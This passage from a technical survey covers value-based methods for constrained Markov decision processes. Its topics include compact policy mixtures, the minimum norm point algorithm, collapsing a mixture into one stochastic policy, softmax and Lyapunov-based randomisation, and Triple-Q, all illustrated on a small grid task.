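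The new $x$ is the measurement vector of a mixture that gives the new policy a weight of $\eta$ and multiplies the older policies' weights by $1-\eta$. The entries of $\lambda$ act as weights on the measurements, as the multipliers do in the game. But the entries of $\lambda$ depend only on how far the current mixture is from the target set, so no second player has to adjust them.

Suppose the first policy on the grid takes the safe route, so $x$ is $(12, 0)$. The closest allowed point is $(11, 0)$ and $\lambda$ is $(1, 0)$, which penalises only steps. The best response is the short route, which gets a weight of 2/3 and moves $x$ to about $(10.67, 0.67)$. Now only the risk is too high, so $\lambda$ penalises only risk and the safe route is a best response. If the learner keeps alternating between these two routes, the weight of the short route goes from 0.67 to 0.33, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.57, and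 gradually approaches one half.

This version saves no memory, because no weight ever reaches zero and the agent has to store every policy. After $t$ rounds, the policy from round $i$ has a weight of $2i/(t(t+1))$. After 100 rounds, the newest policy has a weight of about 2% and the oldest about 0.02%.

### Dropping policies from the mixture

Cai and colleagues remove policies by adapting Wolfe's 1976 minimum norm point method, which finds the point of a polytope closest to a fixed point. Their version replaces the fixed point with the allowed point closest to the current mixture, and recalculates that point every round.

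A round, or major cycle, starts as before: the algorithm finds $\omega$, trains a policy for $\lambda = x - \omega$, and adds that policy to the stored set. It then recalculates all the weights in one or more minor cycles:

1. Among all combinations of the stored measurement vectors whose weights add up to 1, find the one closest to $\omega$. Weights may be negative at this stage, so this only requires solving linear equations.
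2. If every weight is positive, adopt these weights and end the round.
3. Otherwise, shift the current weights towards the new ones until one of them reaches zero. Delete that policy and return to step 1.

The minor cycles involve only the short measurement vectors, so they need no further training.

The algorithm starts at $x = (0,0)$, which lies inside the grid's target rectangle. In the first round $\lambda$ is therefore zero, all policies are equally good and the learner can return any of them. Suppose it returns one that wanders outside the risky region until the episode ends after 500 steps:

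| Round | Closest allowed point | $\lambda$ | New policy | Weights after the round | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | wandering | wandering 1 | (500, 0) |
| 2 | (11, 0) | (489, 0) | short | wandering 0.002, short 0.998 | (11.002, 0.998) |
| 3 | (11, 0.5) | (0.002, 0.498) | safe | short 0.5, safe 0.5 | (11, 0.5) |

In the third round, the only combination of the three policies that reaches $(11, 0.5)$ gives the wandering policy a weight of zero. The algorithm deletes that policy and keeps the other two with weights of one half each, which solves the task.

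If the first policy takes the safe route instead, the algorithm approaches the solution without reaching it. The second round adds the short route with a weight of 0.4, which gives the mixture $(11.2, 0.4)$. The closest allowed point then moves from $(11, 0)$ to $(11, 0.4)$. Aiming at the new point raises the weight of the short route to 0.48, and the next round raises it to 0.496. The gap to the solution shrinks fivefold in each round. Wolfe's original method always stops after finitely many rounds, but the modified version may not, because its target can keep moving.

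### The convergence guarantee

Cai and colleagues define the error of a mixture as $f$ at its measurement vector minus the lowest value of $f$ that any mixture can achieve. They prove that the error falls in every round until the algorithm reaches the optimum, and that after $t$ rounds

$$\text{err} \le \frac{16\,Q^2}{t+2}$$

where $Q$ is the length of the longest measurement vector of any policy.

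The proof shows that a round that deletes at most one policy reduces the error by at least $\text{err}^2/(8Q^2)$. Rounds that delete more may make less progress, but they are fewer than half of the total, since each round adds only one policy and the algorithm cannot delete more policies than it has added.

The table in the paper gives this method and ApproPO the same rate, although ApproPO's bound falls with $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/T$. The rates are the same because ApproPO's bound is on the distance, while, if the problem has a solution, the error here is half the squared distance. For a distance of at most 0.1, the error must be at most 0.005. Converted to a distance, the new bound is about $5.7\,Q/\sqrt{t+2}$. The method therefore saves memory but does not guarantee fewer training runs than ApproPO.

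The bound is very loose on the grid. The wandering policy makes $Q$ at least 500, so the bound guarantees a distance of 0.1 only after at least 800 million rounds. The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the best policy in every round and measures it exactly, whereas ApproPO's bound includes terms for errors in both steps.

### How many policies are enough

After the minor cycles, no stored measurement vector is a combination of the others with weights that add up to 1. In a plane, at most three points can have this property, since they must form a triangle. In $m$ dimensions the maximum is $m+1$, so the algorithm never needs more than $m+1$ policies.

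The mixture usually has fewer than $m+1$ policies. If $m+1$ policies all keep positive weights, their combinations can reach any point, including $\omega$, so the mixture already satisfies the constraints. Until then, the algorithm keeps at most $m$ policies from each round and adds one in the next.

No method that mixes deterministic policies can always use fewer than $m+1$ of them, because Cai and colleagues' one-step problem has $m+1$ actions and needs a policy for each one.

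The method may store one more policy than the linear programme for a CMDP needs. With $K$ cost limits, the linear programme needs a mixture of at most $K+1$ deterministic policies. The method stores up to $m+1$ policies, where $m$ counts every measurement, including the reward. One reward and $K$ limits give $m = K+1$, so the method may store $K+2$ policies.

The extra policy is necessary for some points in the interior of the hull. In a triangle, for example, an interior point is a mixture of all three corners, but a point on an edge is a mixture of only two. The measurement vector of an optimal policy always lies on the boundary of the hull, because otherwise the agent could increase the reward without changing the costs. If a policy only has to satisfy the constraints, its vector may lie in the interior. On the grid, the solution lies on an edge, so two policies are enough, one fewer than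 the limit.

Both counts also hold outside finite problems. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, prove that in a class of episodic problems, a mixture of $d+1$ deterministic policies can match the $d$ expected totals of any policy, even with infinitely many states. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) proves that mixing $N+1$ deterministic policies is enough for an optimal policy under $N$ constraints. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows that the structure of the constraints can lower this number for long-run averages. If the binding constraints span $r$ dimensions, $r+1$ policies are enough, so a constraint that duplicates another does not increase the number needed.

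Such results show that a small mixture exists, but finding it can be hard even when the best multiplier is known. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) points out that exponentially many deterministic policies may tie for best at that multiplier, one for each way of breaking ties. The minimum norm point method avoids listing them all, because each training run produces one policy that would bring the current mixture closer to the target.

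### Tests on the grid

Cai and colleagues compared their method with ApproPO on the grid task, using three different learners.

With tabular Q-learning, the new method made no visible progress for about 100 rounds and then reached the optimum quickly. ApproPO slowed down as it approached the target set, because each new policy received a weight of only $1/t$. Without its cache, it also stored one more policy after every round.

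They attribute the plateau to the moving target point. Suppose the first policy takes the short route, with measurement vector $(10, 1)$. The mixture is still within the step limit, so $\lambda$ penalises only risk, and a safe 60-step path is as good a response as a safe 12-step one. If the learner keeps returning the 60-step path, the algorithm can give it only a tiny weight, because a larger weight would push the average number of steps far from its target. The target moves with the mixture, whose average rises by about 0.01 steps per round. After about 100 rounds the average exceeds 11, and $\lambda$ begins to penalise steps as well. The learner then finds the 12-step route, and the algorithm solves the task in that round. A learner that always chose the shortest of the equally safe paths would avoid this delay.

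In the second experiment, both methods trained their policies with the same A2C agent. Averaged over 50 runs, the new method had a lower error than ApproPO and stored about two policies at a time, an order of magnitude fewer. ApproPO stored significantly more even with its cache of reusable policies. ApproPO's extra settings came from its original paper, and tuning them for this task might have narrowed the gap in error. As in ApproPO's original experiments, the A2C policies could already randomise, so this comparison mainly tests memory use.

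The third experiment, which is closest to the method's purpose, used double DQN with a dueling network, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. Cai and colleagues saved 200,000 steps from the A2C agent's training, and the DQN learned from these without further interaction with the grid. The new method again had a lower error than ApproPO and stored far fewer policies. A deep value-based learner can therefore supply the policies for a small mixture, at least when another agent has already explored the task.

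All three experiments use the same small grid. The network takes 54 inputs, one for each position, and the A2C agent has about 7,700 parameters, so a hundred copies would take roughly 3 megabytes. The experiments show that the method can reduce the number of policies, but the memory saved on this task has no practical value.

Policies are also easy to measure on the grid, because a deterministic policy follows the same path in every episode. One episode is therefore enough to measure its totals exactly. In a noisy environment, the agent has to estimate the totals, and the algorithm uses those estimates to decide which policies to keep and how to weight them.

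Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, the error in the mixture's totals is never larger than the largest error among its policies. But errors cancel less in a small mixture. If each estimate is typically off by 0.1, independently of the others, an equal mixture of 100 policies is off by about 0.01 and an equal mixture of two by about 0.07. Running the two policies for a few thousand more episodes and recalculating the weights would fix this with little extra work. An agent that has only a log can't run more episodes, so Cai and colleagues suggest importance sampling for that case. However, importance sampling gave poor estimates for deterministic policies in Le and colleagues' experiments with long CarRacing episodes.

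### Coupons at Alipay

Several members of the same team later applied mixtures to a problem where memory does matter. In *Marketing Budget Allocation with Offline Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) chose the value of daily cash coupons for tens of millions of users of Alipay, a Chinese payment app. They wanted users to pay with the app on as many days as possible within a budget. They trained on 4.2 million samples from a week in which a small share of users received random coupon amounts.

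The paper tries two ways of keeping the mixture small. The first, AIM-mean, runs the usual game but adjusts the weights of a few stored policies so that their average measurement vector equals the average over all past rounds. It therefore has the same convergence guarantee as the full mixture. With $m$ constraints and a reward, AIM-mean stores at most $m+2$ policies, and the paper proves that some problems need at least $m+1$.

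The second, AIM-greedy, searches all mixtures of the current mixture and the newest policy, and keeps the highest-reward mixture that satisfies the constraints. It may not converge to the optimum, but it never does worse than the best single policy found so far if the measurements are correct.

On held-out data, they estimated how many days each user would pay in the following week. With BCQ, a form of Q-learning for logged data, the results were:

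| What the agent keeps | Estimated days with a payment |
|---|---|
| Best single policy | 5.690 |
| AIM-mean | 5.669 |
| AIM-greedy | 5.702 |

AIM-mean comes last, probably because its average includes poor policies from early in training. AIM-greedy beats the best single policy by only 0.2%. These estimates come from importance sampling with weights capped at 20, which reduces noise but adds some bias.

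AIM-greedy then ran in a week-long live trial against Alipay's earlier system, with 5.5 million coupons for each. Average daily use rose by 0.6% and the cost of coupons fell by 0.8%. Alipay then used the new system for the whole campaign. But the earlier system optimised only the next day's response, and Cai, Jiang and colleagues attribute the gain to the new system's focus on long-term effects. The trial therefore shows that a value-based learner with a small mixture can work at scale, but not that mixing policies caused the improvement.

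### Collapsing the mixture into one policy

An agent can save still more memory by keeping just one policy. Sengupta and colleagues prove that one can select a single policy from a good mixture so that its Lagrangian, which combines reward and weighted costs, is close to the optimal value. They want a single policy because errors in a mixture can cancel out. A vehicle that swerves left in half of its episodes and right in the other half may be in the middle on average without ever driving in the safe lane.

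For an ordinary cost limit, though, the selected policy can have a good Lagrangian value and still violate the constraint. On the grid at $\lambda = 2$, both routes have the optimal value of 11, but the short route has twice the permitted risk.

The alternative is to combine all the policies into one stochastic policy. Suppose the mixture draws policy $\pi_i$ with weight $w_i$, and let $\nu_i(s)$ be the frequency with which $\pi_i$ visits state $s$. The combined policy is

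$$\bar\pi(a|s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(s)\,\pi_i(a|s)}{\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(s)}$$

The policies in a mixture can be combined into a single stationary stochastic policy using the same ratio of occupancy measures that is used to prove such policies are sufficient. The combined policy therefore has the same expected reward and costs as the mixture.

It is tempting to average the action probabilities instead, using only the weights $w_i$. This is wrong because the policies may visit a state with different frequencies. Suppose one policy always reaches a certain room and takes action $a$ there, while another reaches it in 10% of episodes and takes action $b$. If the mixture gives each policy a weight of one half, the correct probability of $a$ in that room is

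$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.91$$

A plain average would give each action a probability of 0.5. In 1,000 episodes, the mixture takes $a$ about 500 times and $b$ about 50 times. An agent that used the plain average and reached the room as often as the mixture would take each action about 275 times. If $b$ is dangerous, this agent would take the dangerous action more than five times as often as the mixture does.

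Plain averaging would fail on the grid too. Both policies reach the cell where the routes split, so a probability of one half is correct there. But the safe policy never enters the risky region, so its actions there may be almost arbitrary after training. Averaging would give those actions half the probability in every cell of the short route, while the correct formula gives them none.

*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) explains that the difference arises because expected totals are linear in the occupancy measure but generally not in the policy. It therefore averages the occupancy measures of all the policies and derives one policy from the average.

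For a small table, the agent can calculate the visit frequencies from the transition probabilities or count them. When the states are images, it will rarely see exactly the same one twice, so counting is impractical. It can instead run the mixture, record which action it takes in each state, and train a new network to predict the probabilities of those actions. In the example with the room, the recorded data would contain about ten cases of $a$ for each case of $b$, so the network would learn a probability of about 0.91 for $a$. With a discount factor, later steps need less weight in training. The agent can then delete the original policies, though prediction errors may change which states it reaches and thus its costs.

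Collapsing also requires that the policies choose actions based on the full state. If they use only part of it, the combined policy may lose information that the mixture retained by following one policy throughout an episode. For undiscounted problems, *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) gives the same formula for models in which episodes end after a finite expected time. Without such a condition, the formula can fail, as in Wagner and colleagues' example where the agent must either leave at once or stay forever.

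The conversion also works in reverse. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) turns a stochastic policy into a mixture of greedy ones by drawing an action for every state and time step before the episode begins. The mixture reproduces the whole occupancy measure, but it can require a huge number of policies. If the stochastic policy randomises between two actions at ten combinations of state and time step, the mixture contains 1,024 greedy policies, whereas matching only the reward and one cost would take at most three.

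Conditional gradient steps can also help a greedy learner use the squared penalty that Lu and colleagues add to make the last policy converge. No fixed per-step reward can represent that penalty, but a linear approximation of it penalises each unit of cost by an amount that depends on the current average, so dynamic programming can find a best response. On the grid with $\lambda = 2$ and a penalty weight of 4, the penalty for a risky step is 4 if the current policy always takes the short route and 0 if it always takes the safe one. The conditional gradient steps therefore push the mixture back towards an even split, and the agent can collapse the result into one stochastic policy.

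*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar penalty with conditional gradient steps and dynamic programming. Its measure of total violation includes only the episodes in which a policy's expected cost exceeds the limit, so a cautious policy in one episode cannot offset a dangerous one in another. Over $K$ episodes, this total grows roughly with $\sqrt{K}$, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero. The algorithm learns a model of a problem with finitely many states and needs an initial policy that stays strictly within every limit.

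## Computing action probabilities in each state

An agent can convert a mixture of greedy policies into one stochastic policy, but only after training every policy in the mixture. Some value-based methods avoid the mixture by keeping the learned values and adding a rule that assigns a probability to each action in a state.

Researchers did not find such a rule easily. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning of Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Weak Derivatives* (2011) says there seemed to be "no obvious way" of modifying value-based algorithms to obtain an optimal randomised policy, and develops policy-gradient algorithms instead.

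### Learning the probabilities beside the values

Q-learning had already produced randomised policies by then, though only by mixing. Djonin and Krishnamurthy (2007), in *Q-Learning Algorithms for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Randomized Monotone Policies*, studied a wireless transmitter with several antennas. In each time slot, it chooses how many bits to send from a buffer. Sending more bits takes more power but reduces delay. The transmitter must use as little power as possible while keeping the average delay below a limit.

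At a fixed multiplier, Q-learning finds a deterministic policy for the combined cost of power and delay. Djonin and Krishnamurthy search for two multipliers and apply one of the resulting policies with probability $q$ and the other with probability $1-q$. If the policies have average delays $D_1$ and $D_2$ on either side of the limit $D$, the right weight is

$$q = \frac{D - D_2}{D_1 - D_2}$$

This assumes that the delays average in proportion to $q$. A transmitter that runs forever and draws a policy only once would keep the same delay, either $D_1$ or $D_2$. If it drew again in every slot, the delays might not average in that proportion, as Beutler and Ross warned. It could instead switch between the policies in long blocks.

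Djonin and Krishnamurthy also speed up the learning by forcing the estimated action values to satisfy a set of linear inequalities. The true action values in their problem satisfy these inequalities, which imply that the best number of bits to send never falls as the buffer fills. With the constraint in place, Q-learning spends no time on policies that violate this rule and so cannot be optimal.

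*Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) uses a faster search to find the two policies. The combined cost of any one policy is a straight line in $\lambda$, so the search can look for where two lines cross. On the grid of Cai and colleagues, training at $\lambda = 0$ gives the short route, whose cost is $10 + \lambda$, and training at $\lambda = 4$ gives the safe route, whose cost is 12. The lines cross at $\lambda = 2$, so two training runs are enough to find the best multiplier.

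The algorithm in Lakshmanan and Bhatnagar's *A novel Q-learning algorithm with function approximation for constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) learns the policy alongside the Q-values, using a separate parameter for each. It handles several limits on average costs through Lagrange multipliers. The policy parameter changes faster than the Q-value parameter, so the policy can adapt to the current values before they change much. The maximum in Q-learning similarly picks the best action for the current table.

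Q-learning can diverge when a function with adjustable parameters replaces the table. Lakshmanan and Bhatnagar report that their algorithm converges because of the two speeds. In their experiments on routing jobs through a network of queues, it satisfied all the constraints once it converged.

A small example shows why learning a probability is still delicate. Suppose the agent on the grid may average 0.25 risky steps, and let $w$ be its probability of taking the short route. The short route is cheaper than the safe one by $2 - \lambda$, so a simple gradient rule (not Lakshmanan and Bhatnagar's own) is

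$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(2 - \lambda), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 0.1\,(w - 0.25)$$

with $w$ kept between 0 and 1. Both updates stop only at $w = 0.25$ and $\lambda = 2$, which is the correct answer. But if the agent starts at $w = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 2$, the pair circles this point without approaching it. Over about 63 updates, $w$ swings from 0.5 to nearly 0 and back. Its average is right, but an agent that stops at the wrong moment takes twice the permitted risk.

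Updating $w$ and $\lambda$ at different speeds doesn't stop the swings. If $w$ moves much faster than $\lambda$, it reaches 0 or 1 before $\lambda$ has changed noticeably, and the agent again takes the same route every time. To make the last policy reliable, the designer has to add something that damps the swings, such as the entropy term or the squared penalty used in recent work on last policies.

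A method with a separate policy parameter is also hard to distinguish from an actor-critic method. *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2023) likewise uses a parameter $\theta$ that determines the probability $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ of each action. Lakshmanan and Bhatnagar's design therefore provides the missing probabilities by giving up Q-learning's main simplification, that the values alone determine the policy.

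### Softmax over the combined values

A softmax can turn the values into probabilities without extra parameters to learn. The agent takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, where $Q$ is the combined value and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the agent favours higher-valued actions. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the softmax approaches the greedy rule.

On the grid, the combined costs are $10 + \lambda$ for the short route and 12 for the safe route. Lower costs are better, so the values are the negatives of these, and the agent takes the short route with probability

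$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\lambda - 2)/\tau}}$$

For a risk limit of 0.25, the exponential must equal 3, which happens at $\lambda = 2 + \tau \ln 3$, or about 2.11 when $\tau = 0.1$. For a limit of 0.9, the agent needs $\lambda = 1.78$. Unlike the greedy rule, the softmax makes the risk a continuous function of $\lambda$, so the agent can reach any limit between 0 and 1 by adjusting $\lambda$ alone.

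The temperature has to suit the problem. The table shows how much the probability changes if $\lambda$ is off by 0.01, and how often the agent would make a move that wastes two steps when its only alternative is a good move:

| $\tau$ | $\lambda$ for a 25% chance of the short route | Chance of the short route if $\lambda$ is off by 0.01 | Chance of the wasteful move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.011 | 11% to 48% | practically zero |
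| 0.1 | 2.110 | 23% to 27% | 2 in a billion |
| 1 | 3.099 | 24.8% to 25.2% | 12% |

An error of 0.01 in the difference between the two learned values has the same effect as an error of 0.01 in $\lambda$. The temperature should therefore be much larger than the errors in the values and much smaller than the gaps between good and bad actions. Such a temperature is easy to choose on the grid, because a bad move wastes whole steps. If there are only two actions and the bad one is worse by only 0.1, a temperature of 0.1 gives the bad action a probability of 27%.

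These small losses add up because the softmax randomises in every state, while the best policy under one limit needs to randomise in only one state. In each state, the softmax policy maximises the expected value plus $\tau$ times the entropy, and with $|A|$ actions the entropy is at most $\ln|A|$. The policy therefore loses at most $\tau \ln|A|$ per decision, and at most $\tau \ln|A|/(1-\gamma)$ in total combined value. With four actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the bound on the total loss is about 14. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the agent would need a temperature of about 0.007, and its value errors would have to be even smaller.

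Softmax policies also make some proofs possible. In an unconstrained problem, a proof can use the value of the best action, which changes continuously even where the best action switches. On the grid, the lowest combined cost is the smaller of 12 and $10 + \lambda$, which has no jump at $\lambda = 2$. A constrained problem also requires the proof to track the reward and the cost separately, and both jump at $\lambda = 2$ under the greedy policy.

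*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) uses a bound on how fast a softmax policy can change. If two parameter vectors $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are at most 1/2 apart and the features have length at most 1, then in every state

$$\sum_a |\pi_{\theta'}(a|s) - \pi_\theta(a|s)| \le 8\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$$

A finite set of closely spaced policies can therefore approximate all softmax policies with bounded parameters. The logarithm of the number needed grows with the number of parameters, not the number of states, which keeps the error bounds manageable in large problems. Greedy policies have no such bound, because a tiny change in the parameters can move a probability from 0 to 1. The softmax bound also weakens at low temperatures, since dividing the values by a small $\tau$ makes $\theta$ large.

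*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (Kitamura, Ghosh et al., 2025) uses a softmax to keep every training episode within a limit on expected cost. The agent uses optimistic estimates of reward to encourage exploration, and pessimistic estimates of safety. It finds $\lambda$ by bisection, repeatedly testing the middle of a range and keeping the half that contains the answer.

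On the grid with $\tau = 0.1$, eight such tests narrow the range for $\lambda$ from 0–4 to 2.109–2.125. At the upper end, the agent takes the short route 22% of the time, just within the limit of 0.25. Bisection with a greedy policy would converge to $\lambda = 2$, but at the upper end the agent would always take the safe route.

The agent of Kitamura and colleagues needs to know one policy that stays within the limit by a margin $\xi$. It follows this policy whenever it is too uncertain about that policy's safety, and the number of such episodes grows only logarithmically. With $d$ features, episodes of $H$ steps and $K$ episodes in total, the regret, meaning the total reward lost compared with the best policy within the limit, is at most

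$$\tilde O\!\left(\xi^{-1}\sqrt{d^5 H^8 K}\right)$$

plus a term that hardly grows with $K$. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. With high probability, no episode uses a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit.

According to Kitamura and colleagues, an earlier algorithm by Ghosh and others has a regret bound of $\tilde O(\sqrt{d^3H^4K})$. But its total violation may grow with $\sqrt K$, and the computation it needs grows with $K^H$, which is $10^{60}$ for 1,000 episodes of 20 steps. The newer algorithm avoids this growth in computation, but its regret bound is larger by a factor of $dH^2/\xi$, which is 4,000 for ten features, 20 steps and a margin of 1. It also needs a safe policy to start from.

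### A small optimisation in each state

In each state, an agent can calculate the best action probabilities subject to a limit on cost, instead of spreading probability over all actions. Each state's limit has to allow some cost, or the agent would be too cautious, but the total cost allowed across all states must stay within the overall limit.

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set these local limits with a Lyapunov function, a tool that engineers use to prove that a system is stable. Here it is a function $L(s)$ that acts as an allowance for future cost. At the start of the episode, $L$ must be no larger than the overall limit $d_0$. In every other state too, the cost of the current step plus the expected allowance in the next state must not exceed $L(s)$:

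$$c(s) + \sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,L(s') \le L(s)$$

If a policy satisfies this inequality in every state, its total expected cost is at most the value of $L$ at the start, which is at most $d_0$. The inequality in each state is linear in the action probabilities.

Chow and colleagues build $L$ from a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that already respects the limit. They calculate its expected cost from each state and add a small extra allowance $\epsilon$ for each remaining step. In the simplest version, $\epsilon$ is the unused part of the limit divided by the expected number of steps in an episode. The agent then solves a linear programme in each state:

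$$\max_{\pi(\cdot|s)} \; \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \big(\pi(a|s) - \pi_B(a|s)\big)\,Q_L(s,a) \le \epsilon$$

where $Q$ is the learned value for reward and $Q_L$ the learned value for the allowance. The programme has one unknown per action. Apart from the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, it has one cost constraint, so it always has a solution that randomises between at most two actions.

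On the grid with a limit of 0.25, suppose the baseline takes the safe route and the two routes split at one cell. The unused allowance is 0.25 and the safe route has 12 steps, so $\epsilon$ is about 0.021. Taking the short route adds one risky step but saves two steps of allowance. The policy can therefore take the short route with probability at most $0.021/(1 - 2 \times 0.021)$, or about 2.2%.

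This new policy becomes the baseline for the next round, which raises the probability to 4.2%. The probability reaches 15% after ten rounds, 22% after 25 and 24.7% after 50. It approaches the correct value from below, so every policy along the way respects the limit. The method is slow because it spreads the unused allowance over all 12 steps, although the agent can use it at only one of them.

The method can also stop at a poor policy. Suppose the safe route has two shortcuts, each with one risky step. One saves a single step and the other saves two. If the baseline takes the smaller shortcut in 25% of episodes, it has used the whole limit and $\epsilon$ is zero. The agent cannot take the larger shortcut without exceeding the local limit at that fork, and taking less risk at the other fork would only lengthen its average route. It therefore keeps averaging 11.75 steps when 11.5 is possible.

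Chow and colleagues prove that their policy iteration never makes the policy unsafe or worse. They prove optimality only for a different allowance, which depends on how far the baseline is from an optimal policy, and only when that distance is small enough. They admit that it is hard to check whether the distance is small enough.

Their deep version, safe DQN, learns three kinds of value from the replay buffer: the objective, the constraint cost and the number of steps left. It combines the last two to get $Q_L$. It trains like DQN, except that the target averages the next state's action values, weighted by the linear programme's probabilities, instead of taking the best value. Solving a programme for every state the agent meets would be slow, so a separate network learns to reproduce the probabilities.

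The experiments tested safe DQN on a 25-by-25 grid with obstacles that the agent could cross at a cost of 1 each. The agent moved to a random neighbouring cell 5% of the time. It had to reach the goal quickly while crossing at most five obstacles on average, or at most one in a harder version. Its input was its position in some experiments and an image of the map in others.

Safe DQN earned a return close to that of unconstrained DQN in some tasks. Once it had found a safe policy, its later policies stayed safe. Agents trained with a Lagrange multiplier chosen by an extensive grid search often earned less and broke the limit more often during training. The experiment supports using local limits for safe training but does not measure how much of the gain came from randomisation. A deterministic version of safe DQN would have been the natural comparison.

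The guarantee covers only agents that start from a safe policy and have accurate values. Chow and colleagues started their agents from random policies, which made the tasks harder but meant that the guarantee did not apply. Safe DQN also needs a policy network alongside its value networks, so it lacks much of DQN's simplicity.

### One set of values for each constraint

In *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal (2019) calculate the probabilities with a game and need no safe policy to start from. They first rewrite every requirement so that an expected total must be at least zero. Like Cai and colleagues, they treat a reward as another requirement by setting a minimum for it, and they use bisection to find the highest achievable minimum.

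The agent's opponent picks one requirement $j$ and keeps to it for the whole game. The agent tries to make even the worst total as high as possible. It stores a separate value $Q(s,a,j)$ for each requirement and chooses its probabilities in each state by solving

$$\max_{\pi(\cdot|s)} \; \min_j \; \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a,j)$$

This is a small linear programme, like the one in the Lyapunov method. The Q-learning update then uses the resulting policy in the next state:

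$$Q(s,a,j) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,j) + \alpha\Big[r_j(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\,Q(s',a',j)\Big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. No multiplier appears, because the opponent has only a finite list of requirements to choose from.

Gattami and colleagues consider a problem with one state, two actions and a discount factor of 0.5. Action 1 earns 1 towards the first requirement and $-1$ towards the second, and action 2 does the opposite. Both totals must be at least zero, so the agent has to take each action half the time. After two updates in their example, the only non-zero entries are 1 for action 1 under the first requirement and 0.5 for action 2 under the second. The linear programme then gives action 1 a probability of 1/3, which balances the two requirements because $1/3 \times 1 = 2/3 \times 0.5$. As learning continues, the entries approach 1 and $-1$, and the probability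 approaches one half.

In a second problem, with three actions, only equal probabilities satisfy the requirements. Across 1,000 simulated runs, the learned probabilities settled at one third each after about 1,000 steps. Here, unlike at the best multiplier, the values determine the probabilities, because the agent keeps the requirements separate instead of adding them into one number.

These two problems have only one state, and the method can fail when there are more. The linear programme treats each state as though the game began there, but the right probabilities can depend on what might have happened if the agent had started in a different state. Gattami and colleagues, however, state a theorem that the learned policy solves the constrained problem from every state.

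Szepesvári's two-state example shows the difficulty. Moving from the left state earns 1 in the first reward and $-1$ in the second. Suppose the agent starts at entrance A, which leads to the left state with probability 0.75, and that the first reward must average at least 0.5 and the second at least 0. The agent meets both requirements exactly if it stays with probability 2/3 when it reaches the left state.

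Subtracting 0.5 from the first reward means that both totals must be at least zero. If the agent stays with probability $p$, the linear programme for the left state maximises the smaller of $0.5 - p$ and $p - 1$. These are equal at $p = 0.75$, so the agent stays 75% of the time and earns only $0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \approx 0.44$ of the first reward, below the required 0.5. The programme for the left state omits the surplus of the second reward that the agent earns whenever it reaches the right state.

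The same conflict remains if each action returns the agent to the entrance and the game goes on for ever. Staying two thirds of the time is then still the only stationary policy that meets both requirements, and the programme on the left still excludes it. The failure is therefore not caused by episodes ending, which would violate the theorem's assumption that the agent can reach every state from every other.

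*Model-Free Algorithm and Regret Analysis for MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2020) also extends Q-learning to produce a stochastic policy, but its game is between the policy and a set of Lagrange multipliers. Over $T$ steps, the algorithm's regret grows with $T^{1/2+u}$ and its total constraint violation with $T^{1-u/2}$, where the designer can choose any $u$ between 0 and 1/2. A small $u$ gives low regret but lets the violation grow almost as fast as $T$. At $u = 1/3$, both grow with $T^{5/6}$.

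*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) also learns separate Q-functions for reward and safety, but for a different purpose. Its safety value is the expected level of safety at the worst moment of a run, not a sum of costs over steps, so the results on how much randomisation a CMDP needs do not apply to it.

### Greedy choice with a changing weight

An agent can also keep the greedy rule and vary the weight on cost while it runs. Its route then changes over time, and over many episodes it takes each route with the right frequency. The repeated game between policy and multiplier works the same way, except that the agent trains a policy to completion in each round and stores it.

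Wei, Liu and Ying (2021) introduced such a method, Triple-Q, in *A Provably-efficient Model-free Algorithm For Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. It is named after its three components: a Q-function for reward, a Q-function for the constrained quantity and a virtual queue, which is a single number that grows when the agent falls short of the constraint. They prove that, without a model or simulator of the environment, Triple-Q achieves zero constraint violation and regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

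In a follow-up paper, Wei, Liu and Ying (2022) extended it to problems without episodes, where the agent maximises its average reward per step. The constraint here requires a second quantity, the utility, to average at least $\rho$. In each step, the new algorithm, Triple-QA, takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + \frac{Z}{\eta}\,C(s,a)$$

where $Q$ and $C$ are the learned values for reward and utility, $Z$ is the length of the queue and $\eta$ is a constant. The ratio $Z/\eta$ acts as the multiplier. At the end of each block of steps, the algorithm updates the queue:

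$$Z \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; Z + \rho + \varepsilon - \text{average utility in the block}\big)$$

The small margin $\varepsilon$ makes the requirement slightly stricter than the real one.

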